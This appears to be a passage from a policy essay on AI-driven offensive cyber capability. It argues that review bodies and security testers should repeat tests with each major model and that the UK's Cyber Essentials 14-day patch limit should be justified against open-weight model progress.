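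A reviewer with deadlines should publish the share of reviews it finished on time. A body that tests security should repeat its break-in tests with each major new model, using a version without safeguards if the developer will provide one. If a control that stopped the previous model fails against the new one, the body should be able to show which requirement it changed in response.

Zero Energy offers an early chance to apply these measures. The NCSC responded almost immediately with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This advice has not yet led to a rule change. The British government has recently updated Cyber Essentials each April, and an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra around April 2027. If that year's update keeps the 14-day limit,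 the government should be able to explain why two weeks is still short enough.
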